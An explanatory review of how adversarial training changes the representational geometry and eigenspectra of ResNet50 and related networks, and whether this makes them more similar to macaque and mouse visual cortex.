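# How adversarial training changes the representational geometry of convolutional networks, and whether it makes them more like biological vision

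## What is adversarial training, and how are networks compared with the visual cortex?

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns a label such as "pig" or "airliner". For most classifiers, anyone with access to the network can compute a change to a picture that flips the label but that no person would notice. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the most damaging change to each training picture within a fixed size limit, and the network learns from the altered picture instead of the original.

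Researchers first took up adversarial training for security, but it also interests neuroscientists. Convolutional networks, which pass small learned filters across an image in layer after layer, are among the best available predictors of how neurons in a monkey's visual system respond to pictures, yet the image changes that fool these networks do not fool people. A network that resists such changes may process images more like a brain does, or it may only have learned a narrow defence. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a way to describe how a network's responses vary across many images (its representational geometry) and a way to compare those responses with recordings from the brain.

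### Perturbations and their limits

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen by optimisation, that alters a network's output. In a typical example from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), adding an imperceptible pattern to a photograph of a pig makes a network classify it as an airliner.

To measure how small a change to an image is, researchers treat the image as a list of numbers. ResNet50, a convolutional network used in much of this research, takes in images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, which makes 150,528 numbers. A perturbation δ is a list of 150,528 changes, and the perturbation limit ε (epsilon) caps its size. The l2 norm measures size as straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm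 is the largest single change in absolute value.

The two limits allow different perturbations, and neither is simply the stricter one. Under an l-infinity limit of 4/255, all 150,528 values may change at once, each by up to four of the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary image file. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 4/255 has an l2 length of about 6.1, so an l2 limit of 3 excludes it. Under that l2 limit, a perturbation spread evenly over the image can change each value by only about two brightness steps. But the l2 limit also allows nine values to go from 0 to 1, which turns three black pixels white, and the l-infinity limit excludes that change.

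### The training objective and how to solve it

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to make the average loss small, where the loss L(x, y; θ) is a number that grows as the network's answer for image x gets further from the correct label y. Adversarial training puts a search inside that goal. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective as a min-max problem:

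min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner part is an attack that searches for the perturbation within the limit ε that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer part trains the weights to keep this worst-case loss small. When ε = 0, the objective reduces to ordinary training.

No practical method solves the inner problem exactly. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, which, despite its name, climbs the loss:

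1. Start from the image plus a random perturbation inside the limit.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the 150,528 input values, that is, how fast the loss would rise if each value rose.
3. Take a step uphill of size η. Under an l-infinity limit the step adds or subtracts η at every value, following the sign of the gradient, because each value has its own allowance and leaving some of it unused gains nothing. Under an l2 limit the step runs along the gradient itself, so that most of the shared budget goes to the values with the most influence on the loss.
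4. If the total change now exceeds the limit, move it back to the nearest permitted perturbation (the projection). For l-infinity this means clipping each change to between −ε and ε. For l2 it means shrinking the whole perturbation until its length is ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Salman and colleagues used three such steps, each of size 2ε/3. With an l2 limit of ε = 3, each step has length 2. Two steps in the same direction from the original image would produce a perturbation of length 4, which the projection shortens to 3. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

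Training then updates the weights on the perturbed images as usual. The justification is Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. As Salman and colleagues note, the theorem assumes a convexity that neural networks lack, so the practice is supported more by experiments than by proof. Mądry and colleagues provided some of that support by restarting the search for perturbations 100,000 times from random points around individual test images, using small images (handwritten digits and CIFAR10 photographs). The searches ended at many different perturbations that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would do no better, though they conceded that a few isolated and much more damaging perturbations could exist. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their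 trained networks still classified more than 89% of the digits correctly, but only 46% of the CIFAR10 photographs.

Adversarial training with K attack steps for each batch of images can take K + 1 times as much computing time as standard training.

### ResNet50 and the public robust networks

ResNet50 is one of the residual networks that Kaiming He and colleagues introduced. It has one convolutional layer, then sixteen blocks of three convolutional layers each, then a layer that scores 1,000 categories, which makes the fifty layers in its name. A shortcut around each block adds the block's input to its output. According to *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026), the shortcut is meant to let gradients flow back through a very deep network without passing through every transformation. *Biologically inspired deep residual networks for computer vision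 applications* (2022) describes the blocks as forming four groups of 3, 4, 6 and 3. From each group to the next, the image grid halves in width and height, from 56 by 56 positions to 28, 14 and 7, while the number of channels (different filters applied at each position) doubles, from 256 in the first group to 2,048 in the last.

Engineers call these four groups "stages". In comparisons with the brain, a "model stage" is any layer whose activations a researcher analyses as one representation, so one group can contain several. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) analysed sixteen model stages of ResNet50 in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*.

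Few laboratories train robust networks from scratch, because trained weights, called checkpoints, are free to download. Canatar and colleagues compared a standard ResNet50 with three robust ResNet50 checkpoints from *robustness*, a software library by MadryLab, a group at MIT. Salman and colleagues released a second family of checkpoints. The accuracies below are percentages of correct first guesses on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train all these networks. Random guessing would score 0.1%.

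| Training | Canatar and colleagues: accuracy | MadryLab: accuracy | MadryLab: accuracy under attack | Salman and colleagues: their own networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.63 | 76.13 | 0.13 (l2, ε = 3); 0.04 (l-infinity, 4/255); 0.01 (l-infinity, 8/255) | 75.80 |
| l2, ε = 3 | 56.25 | 57.90 | 35.16 | 62.83 |
| l-infinity, ε = 4/255 | 61.26 | 62.42 | 33.58 | 63.86 |
| l-infinity, ε = 8/255 | 46.33 | 47.91 | 19.63 | 54.53 |

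Each robust network is attacked with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, using the same norm and limit as in its training. Increasing the attack to 100 steps lowers the l2 network's accuracy only from 35.16% to 35.09%, which suggests that 20 steps are nearly as effective as this kind of attack can be. The standard network fails under much weaker attacks. At an l2 limit of 0.5, equivalent to changing every value in the image by a third of one brightness step, its accuracy is 3.35%, compared with 54.42% for the l2-robust network.

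Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, and the drop grows with the perturbation limit. The ResNet50 models that Salman and colleagues trained fall from 75.80% with no adversarial training to 73.16% at an l2 limit of 0.5, 70.43% at 1, 62.83% at 3 and 56.13% at 5.

Canatar and colleagues took the standard network in the first column from PyTorch, which distributes an older set of ResNet50 weights with 76.13% accuracy and a newer set with 80.858%. They report 80.63%, so they probably used the newer set. If so, the 24-point gap between their standard network and their l2-robust one reflects a more modern training recipe as well as the absence of adversarial training; against the older weights, MadryLab reports a gap of 18 points. Any difference in geometry between the two networks could have the same two causes. The label "ResNet50, l2, ε = 3" also refers to a different network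 in the work of Canatar and colleagues than in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022), which used the checkpoint from Salman and colleagues.

### Activations, eigenvalues and eigenvectors

Suppose a researcher shows P images to a network and records the activation of every unit in one model stage. This gives a matrix X with one row per image and one column per unit. X can have very many columns, since ResNet50 has 56 × 56 × 256 units, about 800,000, at the end of its first group of blocks. It seldom has more than a few thousand rows.

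Principal component analysis finds the main patterns in such a matrix. It usually begins by subtracting each unit's average response, so that only variation across images remains. Multiplying X by its own transpose then gives the Gram matrix, a table of P by P numbers in which the entry for two images is large when the network responds to them alike. This table splits into separate components:

XXᵀ = λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂v₂v₂ᵀ + … + λ_P v_P v_Pᵀ

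Each eigenvector vᵢ is a list of P numbers, one for each image, that describes a pattern of variation, such as high for dogs and low for cars. The eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another. The eigenvalue λᵢ measures how much of the total variation follows the pattern in vᵢ, and dividing it by the number of images gives a variance. The eigenvalues in descending order are the eigenspectrum. The components can also be described as directions among the units, with the same eigenvalues. Patterns across a shared set of images can be compared directly between two networks, but directions among units cannot, because the networks have different units.

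Two networks can have the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors. For example, two networks might each see four images: a dog indoors, a dog outdoors, a car indoors and a car outdoors. Network A has one unit that gives +3 for dogs and −3 for cars, and a second that gives +1 indoors and −1 outdoors. Network B instead has one unit that gives ±3 for the setting and another that gives ±1 for dog or car. Both have the eigenvalues 36 and 4, but the dominant eigenvector separates dogs from cars in A and indoors from outdoors in B. In general, rotating the eigenvectors leaves the spectrum unchanged but changes what the network mainly distinguishes.

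Effective dimensionality compresses the eigenspectrum into one number, the participation ratio:

ED = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The measure is exactly 10 when ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. For networks A and B it is 40² / (36² + 4²), or about 1.2, because one pattern carries most of the variation. A thousand eigenvalues that fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on give about 34. The measure does not depend on the eigenvectors, and it can never exceed the number of images.

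The eigenspectrum also depends on the images used. In an l-infinity-robust ResNet50, Canatar and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of early stages fall more slowly than those of late stages when the images are textures, but faster when they are photographs of objects. A statement that one network is "higher-dimensional" than another therefore needs to specify the image set.

### The visual areas

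In primates, visual signals reach the cortex at the back of the brain and pass through a series of areas. The first is V1, the primary visual cortex, where each neuron responds to edges and stripes of a particular orientation and width within a small patch of the visual field. V2 receives much of its input from V1, and many of its neurons respond to combinations of features found in natural textures. V4 neurons respond to curves, colours and parts of shapes. In inferior temporal cortex (IT), near the end of the series, many neurons respond to whole objects or faces and keep responding when these move or change size.

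The comparisons rely mostly on recordings from macaque monkeys viewing a small number of image sets. Canatar and colleagues used responses to 135 texture images for V1 and V2, and responses to 3,200 images of objects against natural backgrounds for V4 and IT. Kong and colleagues used the responses of 166 V1 neurons from two macaques to 6,250 images, the number left after exclusions. Each of these images stayed on the screen for 60 milliseconds, and the experimenters counted each neuron's electrical spikes between 40 and 100 milliseconds after the image appeared.

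### Encoding models

An encoding model is a linear regression that predicts neural responses from a network's activations. The network is trained on ImageNet and its weights are then frozen, so the regression learns only how to combine the network's units to predict each recorded neuron's responses.

The researcher first chooses a stage of the network, or tries them all and keeps the best. Early stages tend to be best at predicting V1, and late stages at predicting IT. Many laboratories have found this pattern, and Canatar and colleagues also found it across 32 networks. The researcher then runs the experiment's images through the network to get the activation matrix X, and puts the recordings in a matrix Y with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. A random subset of the images is used for fitting. Canatar and colleagues used 60% of the images, and Kong and colleagues used 75%.

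Fitting needs some restraint, because units vastly outnumber images. With 135 textures, 60% leaves 81 images to fix hundreds of thousands of weights per neuron, and countless sets of weights reproduce those 81 responses perfectly. Ridge regression picks among them by penalising large weights:

β̂ = the β that minimises ‖Xβ − Y‖² + α_reg‖β‖²

Here β holds the regression weights, and α_reg sets the strength of the penalty. Canatar and colleagues made α_reg tiny (10⁻¹⁴), so that the regression fits the training images almost exactly while still penalizing large weights. Kong and colleagues mainly used partial least squares, which reduces the activations to 25 combinations that covary strongly with the neural responses and then regresses on those.

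Researchers test the predictions on images that were not used in the fit. Neural predictivity is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to these images. Neural prediction error, which Canatar and colleagues write as E_g, is the squared error of the predictions divided by the total squared neural response. The two measures can give different results. For example, predictions that are exactly half the size of the true responses have a correlation of 1 but an error of 0.25. Still, across the many stages that Canatar and colleagues tested, models that did well by one measure generally did well by the other.

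A neuron's spike count varies when the same image is shown repeatedly, so even a perfect model of the image's effect would have a correlation below 1 with the recorded responses. Researchers therefore estimate each neuron's reliability by correlating its responses in one half of the repeated trials with those in the other half. They adjust this correlation, r, upwards with the Spearman-Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), because an average over half the trials is noisier than an average over all of them. They then divide the model's correlation by the square root of the adjusted reliability. In the V1 data of Kong and colleagues, the median reliability was 0.428, which has a square root of 0.65, so a raw correlation of 0.40 for a neuron with that reliability becomes 0.61 after correction. The correction makes scores easier to compare fairly between neurons, but it also magnifies any error in the reliability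 estimate, most of all for the noisiest neurons. The prediction error E_g is not corrected for noise, and the theory that Canatar and colleagues built on it treats neural responses as if the image alone determined them.

### What a good score establishes

A high score means that weighted sums of a stage's unit activations predict the recorded neurons' responses well on new images of the same kind as those used in the fit. Hand-built models of the later visual areas made little progress towards this. However, a high score doesn't establish that the network works like V1.

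The regression uses whichever of the network's features help predict the neuron and ignores the rest. Suppose a neuron fires for dogs and stays silent for cars. Given enough images, networks A and B above both predict it perfectly, because B's regression puts a larger weight on its faint dog-or-car unit. They get the same score even though the distinction between dogs and cars is the main feature of A's representation and a minor feature of B's. A good score also doesn't always depend on what the network has learned. In V1, Canatar and colleagues found only a small difference in prediction error between trained networks and networks with random weights, whereas training clearly helped in V2, V4 and IT.

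Rankings also change with the number of images used to fit the regression. For IT, one late stage of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, had the lowest error among the plotted stages when the regression had few training images and the highest when it had many. Many networks with different architectures and training methods also end up with nearly the same score, even when other tests show large differences between them. A robust and a standard network may therefore score the same despite differing in geometry, which is why Canatar and colleagues split the prediction error into parts, one for each eigenvector, instead of proposing another single score.

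## What does an eigenspectrum say about sensitivity to small image changes?

An eigenspectrum summarises how responses vary across a set of images, while an adversarial perturbation changes a single image by a tiny amount. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) connected the two in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, proving that if a very large population of neurons responds smoothly to images, its eigenspectrum must fall faster than a particular rate. Researchers have since looked for that rate in brains, and have imposed it on artificial networks to see whether they become harder to fool.

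### The bound on the exponent

Many measured eigenspectra roughly follow a power law, in which the n-th eigenvalue is proportional to n^(−α). If α is 1, the tenth component has a tenth of the variance of the first, and if α is 2, it has a hundredth. When α is small, many components have a sizeable share of the variance, so the population can carry information about many features of an image at once. But the population is also more sensitive to small image changes, because the later components mostly encode fine detail, which changes quickly when the image changes slightly.

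How small the exponent can be depends on d, the number of independent ways in which the images vary. If the responses are a differentiable function of the image, then

α > 1 + 2/d

For images of a line that differ only in orientation, d is 1, so the exponent must exceed 3. The bound falls to 1.25 for d = 8 and 1.02 for d = 100. Natural photographs vary in so many ways that their bound is barely above 1.

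The bound is easiest to derive in a model from Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*. The stimulus is a single angle θ, and the population's responses consist of waves:

1. The n-th pair of components is n^(−α/2) cos nθ and n^(−α/2) sin nθ. The variance of the pair is n^(−α), so the spectrum is a power law.
2. A wave with n cycles changes n times as fast as a wave with one cycle. If the angle shifts by a tiny amount δ, the n-th pair therefore moves by a squared distance of n^(−α) × n² × δ².
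3. Adding up all the pairs gives a total squared movement of δ² × (1^(2−α) + 2^(2−α) + 3^(2−α) + …). The sum in brackets is the squared sensitivity of the code.
4. With infinitely many components, this sum is finite only if its terms shrink faster than 1/n, which requires α > 3.
5. With d angles instead of one, the number of waves up to frequency k grows as k^d, so the n-th wave has a frequency of about n^(1/d). The terms of the sum become n^(2/d − α), and the sum is finite only if α > 1 + 2/d.

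For one angle, the squared sensitivity grows with the number of pairs as follows.

| Exponent α | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,050 | 500,500 | infinite |
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 | infinite |
| 3 | 5.19 | 7.49 | infinite |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.64 |

The bound holds even though real neurons are not tuned to waves like these. Suppose a code has a finite average squared sensitivity G. Any wave faster than k contributes at least k² times its variance to G, so the waves faster than k have a total variance of at most G/k². The n slowest waves therefore miss at most about G/n^(2/d) of variance. The first n principal components capture at least as much variance as any other n patterns, so they miss no more than that. Under a power law, the variance beyond the n-th component shrinks as n^(1−α), which is fast enough only if α is at least 1 + 2/d.

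*The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) distinguishes two failures below the bound. With an exponent between 1 and 1 + 2/d, the responses can still be continuous but not differentiable, and with an exponent below 1 they cannot even be continuous. The wave model with α = 2 is an example of the milder failure. Turning the angle by 0.01 radians moves the response by about 0.18, while a turn a hundred times smaller moves it by about 0.018, which is only ten times less. The response per unit of change grows without limit as the turn shrinks. When the exponent is below 1, the total variance is also infinite.

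The theorem shows that a smooth code must have a steep enough spectrum, but some codes with steep spectra are not smooth. For example, a single neuron could be silent for every image below some average brightness and fire at a fixed rate for every image above it. This code has one non-zero eigenvalue, which is as steep as a spectrum can be, yet an arbitrarily small change to an image at the threshold switches the neuron on.

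### The spectrum of V1

A brain area's spectrum is harder to measure than a network's because neurons respond differently each time the same image appears. Ordinary principal component analysis counts this noise as variance. Stringer and colleagues introduced cross-validated principal component analysis (cvPCA) to remove it. The experimenters show every image twice, find the components from the responses to the first showing, and measure each image's response along each component in both showings. For each component, they multiply the two values for every image and average the products. The noise is independent between showings, so it averages out, leaving the variance due to the images. If the images contribute a variance of 1 to a component and the noise contributes 4, ordinary analysis of one showing gives 5, while the cross-validated estimate is about 1.

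Stringer and colleagues measured the eigenspectrum of about 10,000 neurons in V1 of awake mice viewing some 2,800 photographs from ImageNet. They fitted a power law to components 11 to 500 and found an exponent close to 1. The exponent stayed near 1 after they filtered the photographs to remove the images' own power-law spectrum, in which coarse patterns have much more contrast than fine ones, so that spectrum does not explain the result. They concluded that mouse V1 spreads the variance of its responses across dimensions about as widely as it can while remaining smooth.

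Kong and colleagues applied cvPCA to another team's recordings from macaque V1 and also found an exponent close to 1. They cautioned that the estimate may not have converged with only 166 neurons, compared with 10,000 in the mouse, and that larger recordings are needed to confirm it. A population of 166 neurons has at most 166 components, so the macaque data can't show whether the power law continues through the range that Stringer and colleagues fitted in the mouse. This is a serious limitation because the theorem is about the far end of the spectrum.

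The mouse result has also changed. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, showed that cvPCA is biased. Noise shifts the estimated components away from the true ones, so cvPCA doesn't measure the variance along the true components. In simulations with a known power law and noise like that in the mouse recordings, cvPCA underestimated the exponent. Their method avoids estimating the components. It uses the noisy data to make unbiased estimates of the average of the eigenvalues, of their squares, of their cubes and so on, then finds the spectrum that best matches these averages.

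When they applied this method to the seven original mouse recordings, a single power law did not fit. The spectrum fell slowly over the first ten components, with an exponent of about 0.5, and then faster, with an average exponent of 1.20, compared with 1.01 from cvPCA. The first ten components accounted for about 30% of the variance. Reaching 75% took 357 components on average, compared with 902 under a power law with an exponent of 1. Effective dimensionality, measured by the participation ratio, was still 1.68 times higher than that power law predicts, because the ratio depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues, and the first ten were unusually similar in size.

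These results are consistent with the theorem, since an exponent of 1.2 satisfies the bound whenever the images vary in more than ten independent ways, as photographs surely do. But they undermine the claim that V1's spectrum decays about as slowly as a smooth code allows. Pospisil and Pillow suggest that noise alone might explain the spectrum, because the most efficient code for a noisy input averages over the noise, which makes the spectrum steeper whether or not the brain needs a smooth code.

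### Imposing a spectrum on a network

Brains differ from artificial networks in too many ways for the V1 spectrum to show what causes robustness. A more direct test is to force a spectrum on a network and then attack it. Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, did this with MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They added a penalty to the training loss that compares each eigenvalue from the tenth onwards with a target γₙ that falls as 1/n and starts at the tenth eigenvalue:

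penalty for component n = (λₙ/γₙ − 1)² + max(0, λₙ/γₙ − 1)

The second term penalizes an eigenvalue more for being above its target than for being the same amount below it. An eigenvalue twice its target adds 2 to the penalty, while an eigenvalue of zero adds 1. The networks never trained on adversarial images.

In a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, the penalty produced a spectrum close to 1/n and made the network clearly more accurate under both the fast gradient sign method and 40-step projected gradient descent. Nassar and colleagues concede that the gains are far smaller than those of the best defences. The penalty also spread the variance over many more components than in the ordinary network, so the gains didn't come from squeezing the responses into fewer dimensions. This suggests that steeper spectra aren't always safer.

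The results were less consistent in deeper networks. In a network with three fully connected hidden layers of 1,000 units, imposing a 1/n spectrum on the last hidden layer alone did not help, although the theorem concerns only the mapping from the image to a given layer. Imposing it on all three layers did help. In a small convolutional network, with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters and a fully connected layer of 1,000 units, penalising the last layer worked about as well as penalising all of them. Forcing the second layer of the fully connected network to have a flat spectrum made the network easier to fool, and restoring a 1/n tail in the third layer did not undo this.

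Nassar and colleagues also compared their penalty, which imposes a 1/n spectrum, with one that directly shrinks the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Networks trained with the gradient penalty resisted attacks better, and their spectra did not follow 1/n. A 1/n spectrum is therefore not necessary for robustness, and imposing one was less effective than reducing sensitivity directly.

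Nassar and colleagues tested only an exponent of 1. Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022), in *Different spectral representations in optimized artificial neural networks and brains*, tried a range of exponents in similar networks. They fitted a power law during training and penalised the gap between the fitted exponent and a target. They chose attack strengths that roughly halved each network's accuracy. The limits below are l-infinity limits, meaning the most any pixel value can change on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.01 is about two and a half brightness steps out of 255.

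| Network | Images | Attack limit | Most robust exponent | Most accurate exponent without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 2,000 units | MNIST | 0.05 | higher was better | about 3 |
| Three hidden layers, 1,000 units each | MNIST | 0.05 | about 2 | about 2.4 |
| Two convolutional layers | MNIST | 0.1 | no clear peak | no gain over the unpenalised network |
| Two convolutional layers | CIFAR10 | 0.01 | about 3 | below 1 |

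Ordinary accuracy changed little in the one-layer network, staying between 93% and 95%. On CIFAR10 photographs, the exponent that was best for accuracy was far from the one that was best for robustness.

These results are consistent with the theorem, which sets only a minimum for the exponent. But they are a problem for the idea that an exponent near 1, as in V1, is the best compromise. Gerum and colleagues suggest that the brain needs many dimensions because it handles many tasks, while a network that sorts images into ten classes can discard most of them. All of these networks are far smaller than ResNet50, and neither team tested images at the scale of ImageNet.

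Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, changed a network's geometry and then measured its spectrum. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units one layer at a time, on MNIST and on greyscale CIFAR10 images. In each layer, the loss pushed the average distance between images of different classes to a set multiple, slightly above 1, of the average distance between images of the same class. This network lost accuracy more slowly under fast gradient sign attacks and random noise than one trained in the usual way. Both networks had broken power-law spectra, and the later part fell faster in the more robust one. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference in robustness to this faster decay. However, their training method changed the class structure, the learning rule and the spectrum together, so the steeper spectrum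 could be a by-product and not the cause of the robustness.

### Variance across images and sensitivity at one image

The eigenspectrum alone can't settle how sensitive a network is to small image changes, as a small example shows. Suppose three numbers describe each of the four images from the earlier example, which show dogs and cars indoors and outdoors. The object's shape is s (+1 for dogs, −1 for cars), the background is b (+1 indoors, −1 outdoors), and t is a faint texture that happens to go with the object (+0.01 for dogs, −0.01 for cars). Four networks each have two units and answer "dog" when the first unit is positive.

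| Network | First unit | Second unit | Eigenvalues | Change to the image that removes the dog signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3s | b | 36, 4 | 1 |
| D | 300t | b | 36, 4 | 0.01 |
| E | s | b | 4, 4 | 1 |
| F | 100t | b | 4, 4 | 0.01 |

Networks C and D give exactly the same responses to all four images, so they have the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and no analysis of those responses could distinguish them. Yet fooling D takes a perturbation only a hundredth the size of the one needed to fool C. Networks E and F both have flat spectra, but again one is fragile and the other is not. E is also much harder to fool than D, which has a steep spectrum.

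The gradient of C's first unit with respect to s is 3, while the gradient of D's first unit with respect to t is 300. The spectrum doesn't reflect this difference because t hardly varies across the four images and never varies independently of s. An image of a dog with a car's texture would reveal the difference, and an adversarial perturbation creates such an image.

The theorem avoids this problem by assuming infinitely many images that fill a d-dimensional space, so the set already includes small changes in every one of those d directions. But an adversarial attack can leave that space by changing any of ResNet50's 150,528 input values in combinations that never occur in a photograph, and the spectrum of responses to photographs does not constrain how the network responds to such inputs.

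Even for changes within the space, a finite spectrum is weak evidence about sensitivity. ResNet50 has finitely many units and each of its operations is continuous, so its responses to small changes are bounded whatever its exponent. The infinities in the theorem appear only if the power law continues forever. For high-dimensional stimuli, sensitivity also grows very slowly relative to total variance as components are added. In a version of the wave model with 100 independent angles, the slowest 200 components vary with one angle each, and the next 19,800 vary with two. If the slowest waves have the most variance, the squared sensitivity of the first 1,000 components is therefore between one and two times their total variance, whether the exponent is 0.5 or 3.

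Tatsukawa and Teramae question the inference that a rough code is fragile. They added random noise to the stimulus and to each neuron, then calculated the Fisher information, which limits how precisely any unbiased method can recover the stimulus from the responses. With many neurons, the information stays at its maximum for every exponent at or below the bound and falls above it. For a stimulus defined by one angle, with noise of strength 0.01 in both the stimulus and the neurons, their formula gives 10,000 for exponents up to 3 and about 6,200 at an exponent of 4. A rough code loses no information because its slow components are intact and a good decoder can rely on them. On this account, V1 has an exponent near the bound because a smaller one would require more neural activity without adding information.

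Their calculation assumes weak random noise and an ideal decoder. An attacker chooses the most damaging direction, and the later layers of a trained network are not an ideal decoder, so a network may well be easy to fool through components that a better decoder would ignore. Its vulnerability depends on how those layers weight each component and on how much the component varies. This may be why adversarial training can raise ResNet50's accuracy under attack from almost zero to about a third, even though Kong and colleagues found that its exponents rise only slightly and remain well below 1.

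## How does adversarial training change the eigenspectrum of ResNet50, and why?

Adversarial training makes the eigenspectrum of ResNet50 fall slightly faster on ImageNet photographs, so less of the variance lies in the later components. The main evidence comes from Kong and colleagues, who suggest this happens because robust networks respond less to fine image detail. A later experiment on smaller images suggests the opposite. In the final layer of a ResNet18, the robust network needed about twelve times as many dimensions as the standard one.

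### The measured exponents

Kong and colleagues compared two robust networks, a ResNet50 trained with an l2 limit of 3 and a ResNet18 trained with an l-infinity limit of 0.5/255, to standard networks of the same architectures. They showed each network 2,816 photographs drawn at random from ImageNet's validation set, which is kept out of training, and repeated this with two more random sets. A network responds identically each time it processes an image, so ordinary principal component analysis was enough. They plotted each layer's eigenvalues against their rank on logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line from the 10th to the 999th. The exponent is the steepness of that line.

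In both architectures, the robust network had higher exponents than the standard one across its layers. This held when the line was fit from the 1st to the 1,000th eigenvalue. The increase was small, and the robust networks' exponents stayed far below 1, whereas the smoothness bound for photographs is slightly above 1. In their discussion, Kong and colleagues say the increase occurred in the shallow and middle convolutional layers.

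To compare the networks with macaque V1 more fairly, they used 1,250 greyscale photographs from the macaque experiment and randomly sampled 166 units from the layer that best predicted V1, matching the 166 recorded neurons. Robust and standard networks both still had lower exponents than V1 and needed more components to reach 75% of the variance, so the gap doesn't come from recording fewer neurons than a network has units. The gap in exponents may be wider than measured, because they used cross-validated principal component analysis for V1, which tends to underestimate the exponent.

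The link between robustness and the exponent is much weaker across architectures. Kong and colleagues measured 40 networks, 14 of them robust, and took each network's exponent from its most V1-like layer. They measured accuracy under very small attacks, including an l-infinity limit of a quarter of one brightness step, because larger attacks would have reduced most networks' accuracy to chance. The correlation between this accuracy and the exponent was 0.362 (p = 0.022), which accounts for about 13% of the variation.

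Even this result depended on how they chose the most V1-like layer. The correlation fell to 0.159 (p = 0.327) when they used ridge regression instead of partial least squares. Within an architecture, though, the robust network generally had a higher exponent than its standard counterpart under either method. Adversarial training therefore seems to raise the exponent of a given architecture, but the exponent is a poor predictor of which of two architectures is harder to fool.

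### What an exponent means for dimensionality

A small change in the exponent can greatly change the effective dimensionality. The table below gives values for idealised spectra that follow a power law from the first component to the last. With 2,816 images there are at most 2,815 components, because subtracting each unit's average response removes one.

| Exponent | Effective dimensionality, 1,000 components | Effective dimensionality, 2,815 components | Components needed for 95% of the variance, out of 1,000 |
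|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 510 | 1,286 | 905 |
| 0.75 | 142 | 256 | 841 |
| 1 | 34 | 44 | 688 |

With 1,000 components, raising the exponent from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers effective dimensionality from about 327 to 191, so a "slightly" steeper spectrum could reduce it by about 40%.

For infinitely many components, *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2020) gives the formula

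ED = ζ(α)² / ζ(2α)

where ζ(α) is the Riemann zeta function, the sum of n^(−α) over all whole numbers n from 1 upwards. At an exponent of 2 the formula gives exactly 2.5. As the exponent falls towards 1 the result grows without limit, and at 1 or below, where Kong and colleagues found the networks, effective dimensionality keeps rising as the number of components rises. For such networks the measure partly reflects how many images the researcher used.

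The figures in the table are not measurements of ResNet50. The fit leaves out the first nine eigenvalues, but effective dimensionality depends mostly on the largest ones, so two networks with the same fitted exponent can have quite different effective dimensionalities.

### Sensitivity to fine detail

Since the later components mostly encode fine detail, Kong and colleagues suspected that standard networks have slowly falling spectra because many of their units respond to fine detail, and that adversarial training reduces this. They tested the idea with Gabor patches, which are patterns of parallel stripes that fade out towards the edges. The spatial frequency of a patch is the number of stripe cycles that fit in a given width, so fine stripes have a high spatial frequency. The test had four steps:

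1. Show the network 1,000 patches, combining ten orientations, ten positions of the stripes and ten spatial frequencies from 2.5 to 56 cycles per image.
2. Record one unit from each channel of the layer that best predicts V1. One unit is enough because every unit in a channel applies the same filter at a different position.
3. Average each unit's responses over orientations and stripe positions, and take the frequency with the highest average as the unit's preferred frequency.
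4. Draw 150 units at random and compare their preferred frequencies with those of macaque V1 neurons. Repeat the draw 1,000 times.

The macaque data came from a 1982 study by De Valois, Albrecht and Thorell of 101 neurons near the centre of gaze. Of these, 76 preferred between 1.4 and 5.6 cycles per degree of visual angle, and only 4 preferred more than 8. To convert the networks' frequencies to the same unit, Kong and colleagues assumed that an image covers 6.4 degrees, so the finest patches had 8.75 cycles per degree. The score is 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so identical distributions score 1.

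The score rose from 0.763 for the standard ResNet50 to 0.817 for the robust one. For ResNet18 it rose from 0.771 to 0.790, an increase of only about half the standard deviation across draws of 150 units (0.036 to 0.039). The robust networks had more units that preferred middle frequencies of around 3 cycles per degree, but they still had far more units at the finest frequency than V1 has. Across the 40 networks, the score correlated with accuracy under attack at 0.544, or 0.624 when ridge regression chose the layer, so it correlates with robustness more consistently than the exponent does.

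The experiment supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The scores depend on the assumed width of 6.4 degrees, and doubling that width would halve every unit's preferred frequency. The test also shows which stripes a unit responds to most strongly, but not how much of the variance in the later components comes from units that respond most strongly to fine stripes.

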